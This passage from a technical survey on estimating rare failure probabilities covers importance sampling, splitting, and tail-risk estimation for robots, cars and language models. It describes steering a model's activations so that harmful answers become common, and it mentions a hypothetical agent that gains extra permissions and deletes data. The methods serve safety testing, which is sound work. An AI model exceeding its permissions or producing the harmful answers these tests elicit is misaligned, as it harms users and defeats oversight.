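The proposal gives positive probability to both routes, so the estimator is still unbiased. But a run of 10,000 episodes has only one chance in 100,000 of containing the fault. Practically every run gives a disaster probability of about 0.00001, half the true value, with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the fault occurs, its weight is 0.00001/0.000000001 = 10,000, and dividing by the 10,000 episodes adds 1 to the estimated probability. The estimate is then slightly above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The average over all runs is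 0.00002 only because of these rare overestimates.

The standard error doesn't warn the designer. The true variance of one weighted episode is about

$$0.01 \times 0.001^2 \;+\; 10^{-9} \times 10{,}000^2 \;=\; 0.00000001 + 0.1 ,$$

almost all of it from the fault. The true standard error of the run is about 0.003, which is 160 times the disaster probability and 70 times the standard error of plain sampling with the same number of episodes. But the designer estimates the variance from a run that almost never contains the fault, so the large term is missing, as it was from the error bar of a clean test.

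Other routine checks pass too. The weights should average 1, and the missing fault lowers their average by 0.00001, a hundredth of the average's normal variation between runs. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls far below n when a few weights dominate, but here it is about 9,900 out of 10,000. A longer run makes the estimate more misleading, because with a million episodes the standard error shrinks to 1 per cent of the reported figure while the chance of seeing the fault is still only one in a thousand.

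One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the episodes, say a tenth, from the natural distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and the standard error can't be more than about three times that of plain sampling. But the natural episodes seldom include the missing route. There are only about 1,000 of them in a run of 10,000, so a run has a 1 per cent chance of containing the fault, and in the other 99 per cent of runs the estimate is still half the true risk.

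Under-coverage is therefore the main danger in importance sampling, and how likely it is depends on how the designer finds the proposal.

### Turning up a known rate

Importance sampling is safest when the designer changes only one number. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, consider events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a network link failing. At each step, their simulator draws the next state from a "rare event" distribution with probability ε and from a "normal" distribution otherwise. They replace ε with a larger rate ε̂ and leave both distributions unchanged. A rare step then has weight ε/ε̂ and a normal step has weight (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Every kind of rare event becomes more common in the same proportion, so none is left out of the sampling.

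Their algorithm also chooses the rate ε̂. The best rate is the share of the policy's long-run value that comes from the rare events, which for the robot's cost is the two-thirds found above. This share is unknown at first, so the algorithm starts at one half and adjusts the rate as its estimates improve. It also keeps the rate away from 0 and 1 so that it continues to sample both rare events and ordinary steps.

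Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network joining ten North American cities, in which each link fails about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm settled on a rate of about one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimate of a simple policy's value converged quickly, while a standard learning method that sampled failures at their natural rate gave erratic estimates and converged slowly. On longer runs the two methods reached the same value, which is good evidence that the importance weights corrected for the higher failure rate.

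However, Frank and colleagues assume that the designer knows the true rate ε at which failures occur and wants to know what they cost. That suits gusts with a weather record or parts with a service history, but not Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, whose failure rate had to be estimated. The humanoid's falls also depended on the agent's own actions, which this model excludes.

### Learning where the failures are

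When a failure comes from the interaction between the agent and its environment, there is no single rate to increase. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as an opponent that chooses moves, such as the actions of other cars or the noise in a sensor. Let v(s) be the probability of eventual failure from state s. The ideal opponent multiplies the natural probability of each move by v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the next state, so a move that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as likely. This is the zero-variance proposal written one step at a time. It again depends on unknown failure probabilities, so the method estimates v and the proposal together, using each to improve the other.

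Xu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In a small grid world, where a trained agent failed in about 4 episodes per 1,000, their method's estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The reduction in time steps was smaller, about ninefold. They counted an estimate as settled when it had changed by less than 1 per cent over the last 2,000 steps. This rule can't detect under-coverage, because the estimate in the two-route example is also steady.

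O'Kelly and colleagues used a more general recipe, the cross-entropy method, on a simulated car sharing a 2 km stretch of highway with five others. The random conditions are the starting positions, angles and speeds of the cars and 404 numbers that determine how the other drivers behave. O'Kelly and colleagues measure danger by the shortest time to collision in the episode, and the rare event is a time below some threshold. The method works in rounds:

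1. Draw some thousands of episodes from the current proposal.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1 per cent and weight them back to natural conditions.
3. Move the proposal towards the picked episodes, and repeat.

The first rounds don't need any crashes, because the most dangerous 1 per cent of ordinary traffic shows which conditions lead to trouble. Later rounds sample more dangerous conditions until the selected episodes reach the threshold. The final proposal distribution boxed the test car in and made the cars behind it drive about 20 per cent faster.

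It produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, a modest gain compared with the robot's. O'Kelly and colleagues also ran 1.3 million episodes with plain sampling to check the estimates for a car that drives by lidar (laser ranging). The figures are events per million episodes, with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Plain, 1.3 million episodes | Cross-entropy, 100,000 episodes | Plain, 100,000 episodes |
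|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the rarest threshold, sampling from the proposal was as precise as running about two and a half times as many plain episodes. At the two most common thresholds, it made almost no difference. More worryingly, the cross-entropy estimate was below the estimate from the long plain run at three of the four thresholds, and at 0.19 the gap was about two and a half standard errors.

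For a second car, which drives from camera images, the cross-entropy estimates were only 44 to 67 per cent of the plain ones at all four thresholds, from 50,000 episodes each. O'Kelly and colleagues describe the cross-entropy estimates as better calibrated, and their error bars are mostly narrower. But there was no plain run with more episodes to check them against, and under-coverage also produces low estimates with narrow error bars. There is some reason to suspect it here, because the proposal has a single peak for each random quantity and so can't concentrate on two separate kinds of crash at once. The gap could also be due to chance, since the four thresholds share the same episodes.

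In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on a robot's past failures to score how risky a condition is. (A network can also learn from the failures of weaker versions of the agent, as Uesato and colleagues' did.) He and colleagues use the scores both to collect training data and to test the result. In one test, a simulated four-legged Go2 robot walks over bumps and hollows. At each step the sampler picks one of 10,000 terrain shapes. It favours those with high scores but spreads 1 per cent of the probability evenly over all of them, so the weight of a single choice can't exceed 100. But the weights of successive choices multiply, so the weight of a whole episode can be much larger.

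He and colleagues estimated from 119,990 episodes that the robot's original policy had a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many episodes. Their sampling produced at least 681, the number of the original policy's failures that their improved policy avoided under the same conditions.

They also tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, choosing 50 starting arrangements in the same way. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.2 to 16.7. The effective sample size was 12.4, so by that measure the 50 unequally weighted trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. He and colleagues rightly say that one should judge the gain in precision from the observed weights and outcomes. That works for ordinary noise, but if the sampler missed a route to failure,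 neither the weights nor the outcomes will show it.

### A proof that the shortfall can stay hidden

Two papers on a method called Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation prove that a standard choice of proposal has the same effect as the seemingly contrived one-in-a-billion probability in the two-route example. They are Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, and a fuller version, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*.

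Suppose that a single condition X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that disaster strikes if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The designer knows only about the upper side and moves the centre of the bell curve to γ, the most likely point of failure there. The weight of a draw is then

$$w(x) = e^{-\gamma x + \gamma^2/2} .$$

For example, let γ = 4 and k = 0.75, so that the disaster happens when X is above 4 or below −3. Under the original distribution, X is above 4 about 32 times in a million and below −3 about 1,350 times in a million. The proposal, centred on 4, produces a value below −3 about once in 780 billion draws. Almost every run will therefore give an estimate of about 0.000032, when the true disaster probability is about 44 times higher. If a value below −3 did appear, its weight would be at least e²⁰, or nearly half a billion.

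Arief and colleagues consider the case where the disaster becomes rarer as γ grows, but the number of samples n grows only as a power of γ. They prove that the chance that the estimate differs from the upper side's probability by more than a fraction ε is at most of order γ/(nε²). They also prove that, with the same high probability, the noise measured from the samples (the average squared term divided by the squared average) is at most of order γ, while its true value grows exponentially. The designer therefore sees a steady estimate with a modest measured error, even though the estimate is wrong.

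The theorem covers k up to 3, but the under-estimate is serious only when k is 1 or less. Above 1, the missed side is the rarer of the two, and its contribution to the total quickly shrinks to almost nothing as k grows.

Arief and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a simulation with two random inputs and two separate regions of failure. At one setting the true probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the regions and gave an estimate of about half the true probability, with a stated error under 5 per cent at nearly every setting. Multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, underestimated the probability by 30 to 40 per cent. The cross-entropy method with two bell curves was accurate, but choosing two requires knowing or guessing that one is not enough.

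The known remedy is to find every dominating point, meaning the most likely failure in each part of the failure region, and to sample from a mixture of bell curves with one centred on each point. Each bell curve covers the failures that lie beyond its dominating point, where the weights are never larger than at the point itself, so no failure can carry an enormous weight. The number of episodes needed then grows as a power of log(1/p) instead of in proportion to 1/p. For the robot log(1/p) is 11.5, and for a disaster ten times rarer it is only 13.8. Missing even one dominating point can destroy this guarantee, and a designer who can only run the simulator and see the outcome cannot be sure of finding them all.

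### Accepting an over-estimate

Arief and colleagues estimate the probability of a larger set that certainly contains every failure, instead of estimating p itself. They can construct such a set by assuming what they call orthogonal monotonicity. Each condition is measured so that larger values are more dangerous, as with gust strength or floor slipperiness. They then assume that if the agent fails under some combination of conditions, it also fails under every combination that is at least as bad in all respects.

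An agent that stays upright in one combination of conditions will therefore stay upright in every combination that is milder in all respects. Each safe episode marks a box of conditions as safe, from the tested combination down to the mildest. Everything outside these boxes counts as failure, even if untested, so an unexplored route to disaster raises the estimate, whereas in ordinary importance sampling it would lower it.

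The boxes together have a jagged edge, and the proposal needs a bell curve at each of many corners. In the two-input simulation the boxes produced 64 dominating points, although the true failure region has two. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe episodes from failures with a smoother boundary. They then adjust its threshold until everything that it classes as safe lies inside the boxes. An optimisation program finds the dominating points of the remaining region one at a time, and importance sampling estimates that region's probability. The result satisfies

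$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat p < (1-\epsilon)\,p\big) \le \delta ,$$

so the estimate is unlikely to be much too low. The guarantee places no limit on how much too high it can be.

In the two-input simulation, the bounds held at every setting, even though the method took its first batch of samples from the flawed single-curve search. Using the boxes without the network gave upper bounds up to a hundred times looser. Arief and colleagues also simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with the driver's behaviour changing at random every four seconds. Plain sampling found no crash in 10,000 runs. They calculated that their method would need 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check that the crash rate is below one in 100 million, while plain sampling would need 3.7 months. But nobody knows the true crash rate in this test, so the test doesn't independently confirm the bounds.

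The guarantee also depends on the monotonicity assumption, and Arief and colleagues describe the driving task only as close to monotone. Trained policies may well violate the assumption. For example, a car might handle both gentle and violent braking ahead but crash at an intermediate pattern missing from its training. A safe episode with violent braking would then cause the method to treat a box containing the crash as safe, and the supposed upper bound could be too low.

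The designer must also know in which direction each condition becomes dangerous. Otherwise, the method needs safe episodes for every combination of directions, and the fifteen random inputs of the driving test have 32,768 combinations. The method also assumes that extreme values of the inputs are about as rare as under a bell curve. Even when these assumptions hold, the designer may reject a good policy because the bound is too loose, though this is usually a better error than accepting a policy that is too likely to cause a disaster. A loose bound is more likely if few of the first samples fall near the edge of the failure region.

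### The natural distribution has to be written down

Every weight has f(x) in its numerator, so the correction is accurate only if the simulator's natural distribution is. If gusts really occur once in 10,000 episodes but the simulator gives them a probability of 1 in 100,000, the weights are ten times too small, and the estimate is 0.00001 with a standard error of 10 per cent when the true value is 0.0001. More episodes don't help, because the gusts in the run all come from the proposal and give no information about how often real gusts occur. Even the Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation bound is an upper bound only for the distribution that the designer supplied.

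O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their crash probability is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. They learned other drivers' behaviour from recordings of highway traffic and chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. The curse of rarity also affects these recordings, which contain few dangerous manoeuvres, so the learned distribution is least reliable where crashes happen.

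The four-legged robot's failure rate depends even more plainly on the choice of terrain distribution. The test treats 10,000 terrain shapes as equally likely, with heights from 10 cm below ground level to 10 cm above it. The failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 applies to this terrain, and a warehouse floor or a mountain path would give a different rate. He et al. warn that a finite pool of test conditions may not match real deployment, and that their results are not a safety certification. Conditions that the simulator can't produce, such as a loose cable on the floor, have f(x) = 0, so they contribute nothing to the estimate under any proposal.

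A designer who is unsure of f can at least test how much it matters. If the proposal covers whatever a different natural distribution makes likely, the same run can give an estimate under that distribution, because only the weights change. Recalculating with gusts at 1 in 10,000, for example, multiplies the robot's estimated disaster probability by ten without new episodes. An error in f also harms the search for dangerous scenarios less than it harms the probability estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their method can still find these scenarios efficiently when the natural distribution is wrong, and that engineers can work on fixing them without knowing their exact probability.

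## Importance sampling over long sequences of decisions

The gust that causes the robot's disaster strikes at most once per episode, so a single ratio corrects for making it common. Most agents meet fresh chance at every step. The driver ahead brakes a little harder or softer, or the next patch of ground is a little higher or lower, and a tester who wants to provoke a crash usually has to alter many of these disturbances. The weight of an episode is then a product of one ratio per step:

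$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{f(x_t \mid s_t)}{g(x_t \mid s_t)} ,$$

where x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state in which it occurs. The rules by which the simulator moves from one state to the next are the same under both distributions, so they cancel.

### How small changes multiply

Each ratio averages 1 under the proposal, and so does their product, but the spread of the product grows with every step. If the ratios are independent and each has a second moment (the average of its square) of 1.05, the second moment of the product after T steps is 1.05 raised to the power T. This is 2.7 after 20 steps, about 130 after 100 and about 17,300 after 200. After 1,000 steps, the longest episode in the humanoid task, it is about 1.5 × 10²¹.

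If the disturbance is normally distributed, the tester gets a second moment of 1.05 by slightly shifting the mean, by 0.22 standard deviations. After 200 such shifts, the median weight is about 0.008, and about one episode in 1,100 has a weight above 130. Those few episodes supply half of the average weight of 1, and nearly all the others contribute almost nothing.

How much this harms the estimate depends on which episodes have the large weights. Suppose disaster strikes when the 200 disturbances add up to more than 3.1 standard deviations of their usual total. This happens naturally in about nine episodes out of 10,000, and in half of all episodes with the nudges. The large weights all belong to safe episodes, which contribute nothing to the estimate of p, and 1,000 episodes give p with a relative standard error of about 6 per cent. Now suppose the disaster depends only on a hard shove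 at step 37. The other 199 ratios are then irrelevant to whether disaster strikes, but they still multiply the weight of each disastrous episode by a random factor with a second moment of about 16,500.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. Let r be the share of the proposal's episodes that end in disaster. Then

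$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right] ,$$

where χ² is the variance of the disasters' weights divided by the square of their mean. The first term shrinks as disasters become common. The second is zero only if the proposal has made every disaster more likely by the same factor. A tester who pushes harder on every step usually improves the first term and worsens the second.

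### Effective sample size

The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size (ESS), (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as the weighted ones. As the number of episodes n grows, the ESS approaches n divided by the second moment of the weights. By this formula, 10,000 episodes of 200 steps in the example have an ESS of 0.6.

A tester who calculates the ESS from a run of 10,000 episodes will typically get a few dozen instead. Half of the second moment comes from weights above two million, which occur about once in five billion episodes, so a typical run doesn't contain them. The measured ESS is therefore too high when the weights are most extreme.

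To judge an estimate of p, the tester should calculate the ESS from the weights of the disasters alone, since the safe episodes add nothing to the estimate. Even this ESS doesn't reflect routes to failure that the run never sampled. In the robot's run with the undiscovered sensor fault, the gust disasters all have the same weight, so their ESS is as high as possible although the estimate is half the true probability. Yang and colleagues note that, in their own method, unobserved routes can make χ² arbitrarily large while the measured ESS stays high, so they use the ESS only as rough feedback during training.

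### Disturbing the system according to its state

A tester can keep most of the ratios near 1 by using a state-dependent proposal, which alters the disturbances only in states where they matter. Xu and colleagues trained an opponent of this kind in a grid world, but their proof covers only a finite number of states. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks to extend the idea to continuous states.

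Their proposal q_θ(x | s) gives the probability of each disturbance x in state s, and training adjusts its parameters θ. The target is the ideal proposal q*, the natural distribution restricted to failures. Corso and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q* to q_θ, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Up to a constant, this amounts to

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q^{*}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_{\theta}(x_t \mid s_t)\Big] ,$$

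where τ is a failed episode. In words, the proposal should make the natural failures as probable as it can. If it gives almost no probability to some kind of failure, the logarithm becomes a large negative number, so the objective penalises under-coverage. But the penalty applies only if that kind of failure is among the samples. Failures are scarce at first, so training tightens the definition of a failure in rounds, as in the cross-entropy method.

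Corso and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances upright for 20 steps while random torques push it. It falls, to the left or the right, about twice in 100,000 episodes. They gave each method 50,000 episodes and repeated each experiment ten times. Plain sampling missed the true rate by about 100 per cent on average. The cross-entropy method missed by 52 per cent with a proposal that ignored the state, and by 51 per cent with a single state-dependent proposal, which found only one of the two ways to fall. The state-dependent proposal's errors varied by only 2 percentage points between repeats, so running the test again would have given a similar wrong answer. Training two proposals together cut the error to 10 per cent, because each covered one direction.

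That 10 per cent is about as small an error as the experiment could detect. Corso and colleagues estimated the true rate from five million plain episodes, which contain about 98 falls, so their estimate has a standard error of 10 per cent. They also report that their algorithms failed in early trials with many disturbance variables per step.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, keep the same objective but estimate it differently, because weighting the proposal's own episodes gives a very noisy training signal when the episodes are long. They maintain a set of episodes and repeatedly draw a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal, accepting it with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old episodes. Over many rounds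 the set comes to resemble the natural failures, and they train the proposal to fit it. Since a yes-or-no failure test would give every safe episode a weight of zero, they replace it with a steep but smooth function that gives near misses more weight than episodes that stay far from failure.

They compared four methods on the pendulum and three larger systems: a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and the system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. Each method again had 50,000 episodes. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

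| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 dive | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On the two aircraft systems, the method of Corso and colleagues gave estimates that averaged less than a tenth of the true failure probability. Plain sampling would have been safer for a tester because its estimates are noisy but not systematically low. The newer method did well even over 200 steps with six disturbance variables each. For the F-16, its proposal gives the controller a false roll angle just before the pull-up, which delays the manoeuvre. On the pendulum, it pushes in whichever direction the pendulum is already leaning,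 so a single network covers falls to both sides.

The reference probabilities come from ten million plain episodes and have standard errors of 4 to 7 per cent, so the smallest errors in the table are again close to the limit of measurement. All four systems fail at least about twice in 100,000 episodes, so the results don't establish how the method behaves on much rarer failures.

### Splitting a small probability into moderate ones

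Splitting avoids weights altogether. Suppose that a disaster has a probability of one in a million and that a score measures how close an episode came to it. The tester sets six levels of the score, L₁ to L₆, with L₆ marking the disaster itself, so that one episode in ten reaches the first level and one in ten of those that reach any level also reaches the next. The disaster probability is the product

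$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{6} \mathbb{P}(\text{reach } L_k \mid \text{reached } L_{k-1}) = 0.1^6 = 0.000001 ,$$

with every episode counting as having reached L₀. Each factor is easy to estimate:

1. Run 1,000 episodes and count those that reach the first level, about 100.
2. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Alter the copies at random, in a way that respects the natural distribution and keeps them above the level, so that they stop being identical.
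4. Count those that reach the next level, and repeat.

If the copies were fully independent, each factor would have a standard error of 9.5 per cent, and the product of all six would have a standard error of about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million episodes for that accuracy, compared with 6,000 here plus whatever step 3 requires. In practice the copies share ancestors, so the true error is larger.

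The method depends on a score that rises as failure approaches. The score could be based on the height of the humanoid's head, which drops before a fall. If the score is 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else, there are no intermediate levels, and all thousand episodes in the first batch will score 0. A poor score can also make the tester discard the wrong episodes. If those leading to the sensor fault look ordinary until it occurs, the tester drops them at the first level and keeps episodes with strong gusts. Splitting also gave estimates that were too low in the two-input simulation by Arief and colleagues.

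The ideal score for an unfinished episode is the probability that it will end in disaster. Yang and colleagues point out that this score doesn't help, because its value before the first step is the probability we are trying to estimate.

### A language model as the policy

A language model fits the same description as the robot. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer thousands of times and a harmful one once.

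Importance sampling is easier to apply to this policy in one respect. For a fixed prompt, all the randomness comes from the model, and the tester can read its token probabilities exactly, so the estimate doesn't depend on a wind record or traffic model that could be wrong. But the length problem is acute, because every token contributes a ratio to the weight.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

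To estimate the rates with fewer samples, they built a proposal by steering the model. They averaged its internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, then added the difference to the activations while the model wrote, which made harmful answers more common. They limited the importance weights in two ways. They blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's at every step, and they switched back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, after which every ratio is exactly 1. They chose the settings for both with a cross-entropy search on a tenth of the requests.

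The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for probabilities that small, because plain sampling used only 10,000 answers per request. At a probability of one in 10,000, that many answers contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. A second model decides which answers are harmful, so if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a measured rate of that size may consist entirely of its mistakes.

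### Altering the model's weights

Yang and colleagues went much further into the tail. Their proposal is a copy of the language model with slightly changed parameters, so one adjustment shifts the token probabilities in every context at once. Training maximises

$$\text{surrogate} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{divergence from the original model} .$$

The surrogate is a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so it can guide training even when the event occurs in none of the sampled answers. For example, if the event is that a chosen word appears somewhere in the answer, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word over all positions. The surrogate must cover every route to failure, because training under-samples any route it misses. It may also give high values to some answers that are not failures, but this only wastes samples. For an agent that gains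 extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest that a surrogate for the deletion command alone could be enough, since every such failure contains that command.

The divergence term keeps the proposal close to the original model at every token, which stops training from concentrating all the probability on one convenient way of producing the event. During training, the multiplier λ rises when the ESS is below a target and falls when it is above. The programme first uses the ESS of the whole batch, then switches to the ESS of the answers that contain the event once those answers make up a tenth of the batch.

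The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less compute than plain sampling for the same accuracy, even counting the compute used for training. For answers of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples from the trained proposal were enough for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling would have needed 92 million.

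With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude over 60 events rarer than one in 10 million. For a typical event, 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. If the true probability is one in 100 million, an estimate could be one in seven million or one in 1.5 billion. These estimates are crude, but sampling 128 answers directly would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

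The gains were smaller on harder tasks. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 at the same length and rarity. Including training, the largest gain was 35 times for events that require three given words in a given order and 11 times for three words in any order, partly because the proposal has to cover every ordering. Training takes 38,400 sampled answers however common the event is, so for one event with a probability of 0.26 per cent the method needed about 60 times as many samples as plain sampling. Yang and colleagues also chose events with surrogates they knew to be informative, and no answer was longer than 50 tokens. Agents on long tasks write thousands of tokens, and the failures that matter most seldom have a ready-made surrogate.

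### Extrapolating along a model's own training

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the fact that developers often make a failure rare by further training, known as fine-tuning. They compare the token probabilities of the model before fine-tuning, p_M, with those after it, p_N, and define a family of models

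$$\log p_{\alpha} = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) + \text{constant} .$$

This α is a position along the family and is unrelated to the α in CVaR. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original is at α = 0. Positive values move past the original in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, and failures become common as α increases. Measuring how far each model in the family is from the original suggests where to sample, without labeling any answers as failures.

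Reichherzer and colleagues then draw about 1,000 answers from a single amplified model, label them and calculate the failure rate P. They also calculate the slope s of the logarithm of that rate, which equals the average, over the sampled failures, of how fast each one's own log-probability rises with α. The estimate for a model at position β is

$$\hat P(\beta) = P\, e^{(\beta - \alpha) s} ,$$

a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The same answers also give an ordinary importance sampling estimate, which doesn't need the line to be straight but does need the amplified model to produce every important kind of failure.

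In their tests, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, wrote short pieces of code, and insecure code counted as a failure. The tests covered 41 targets with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, and the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of them. On one-line expressions, where a failure takes a single form, importance sampling with a separately chosen proposal was slightly more accurate but needed about four times as many labelled answers. On whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways, the two methods' estimates diverged. The table shows six of the twelve function targets. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures, and the last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count.

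| Failures per 10,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 11 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 39 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The first row shows the two-route example in real data. Importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.008 to 0.02 times the true rate. In the second row, one rare failure with a huge weight pushed the estimate eleven times too high. With nearly complete coverage, importance sampling was the better method. The tester can't calculate the coverage beforehand, since that requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check, because a large gap means that at least one is wrong. However, both can be wrong in the same direction, as in the third row.

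### When the rare thing is the input

These tests fix the prompt and let the model's answers vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton instead draw the input at random from a known distribution, let the model always choose its most likely next token, and estimate how often that token is a particular rare one. This corresponds to an agent with a fixed policy that meets a rare situation. Researchers have used extreme value theory to study a different question, how the worst failure rate grows with the number of users' queries.

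*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares its own method with those of Wu and Hilton on small models of one, two and four layers. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each of the model's recorded internal activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder, which turns n activations into n² artificial ones. The two parts are not fully independent, and the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest tokens.

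Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations instead. Their score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. This margin is negative for nearly all inputs and rises smoothly to zero at the event. The copies move under a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations. The estimates were centred closer to the truth, but their errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real tail.

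### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

All these comparisons need a true value, and plain sampling can't supply it for the rarest events. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 billion samples. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs. An event that rare would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so their reference values for the rarest tokens have a relative standard error of about 50 per cent.

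For the appearance of a token v, Yang and colleagues found a cheaper route. They run the original model and, at each position until v appears, record the probability that the model gave to v:

$$p = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}\Big] ,$$

where y_{<ℓ} is the text before position ℓ. Every answer contributes a small positive number even though v almost never occurs, and one batch of answers serves every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest GPT-2 events at 50 tokens, the standard error was 0.74 per cent. This works because the model states the probability of the event at every step. It gives no reference value for "the agent deleted the customer's data", so success on token events is only indirect evidence about failures of that kind.

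The error measure matters as much as the reference. A common choice is the squared relative error, (p̂/p − 1)². An estimate ten times too high scores 81, while no underestimate can score more than 1. A method that always estimates zero therefore beats one that is always three times too high, which scores 4. Yang and colleagues found a real case where the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement over plain sampling by this measure. The average error over repeated runs is also unstable, because a single huge overestimate can dominate it and a modest number of runs will usually miss such an overestimate.

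They use the log error |log₁₀(p̂/p)| instead, which is 1 for an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. They report its 95th percentile over repeated estimates, which by design ignores the worst 5 per cent. An estimate can also miss a route to catastrophe and still have a small log error. The robot's importance sampling run that never finds the sensor fault has a log error of 0.3 almost every time, well inside a tolerance of one order of magnitude.

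Log error penalizes a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally, but an underestimate can put a dangerous agent into service, while an overestimate causes a delay. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester in the field wouldn't have those probabilities.

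Parulekar and Liu generalise this loss to

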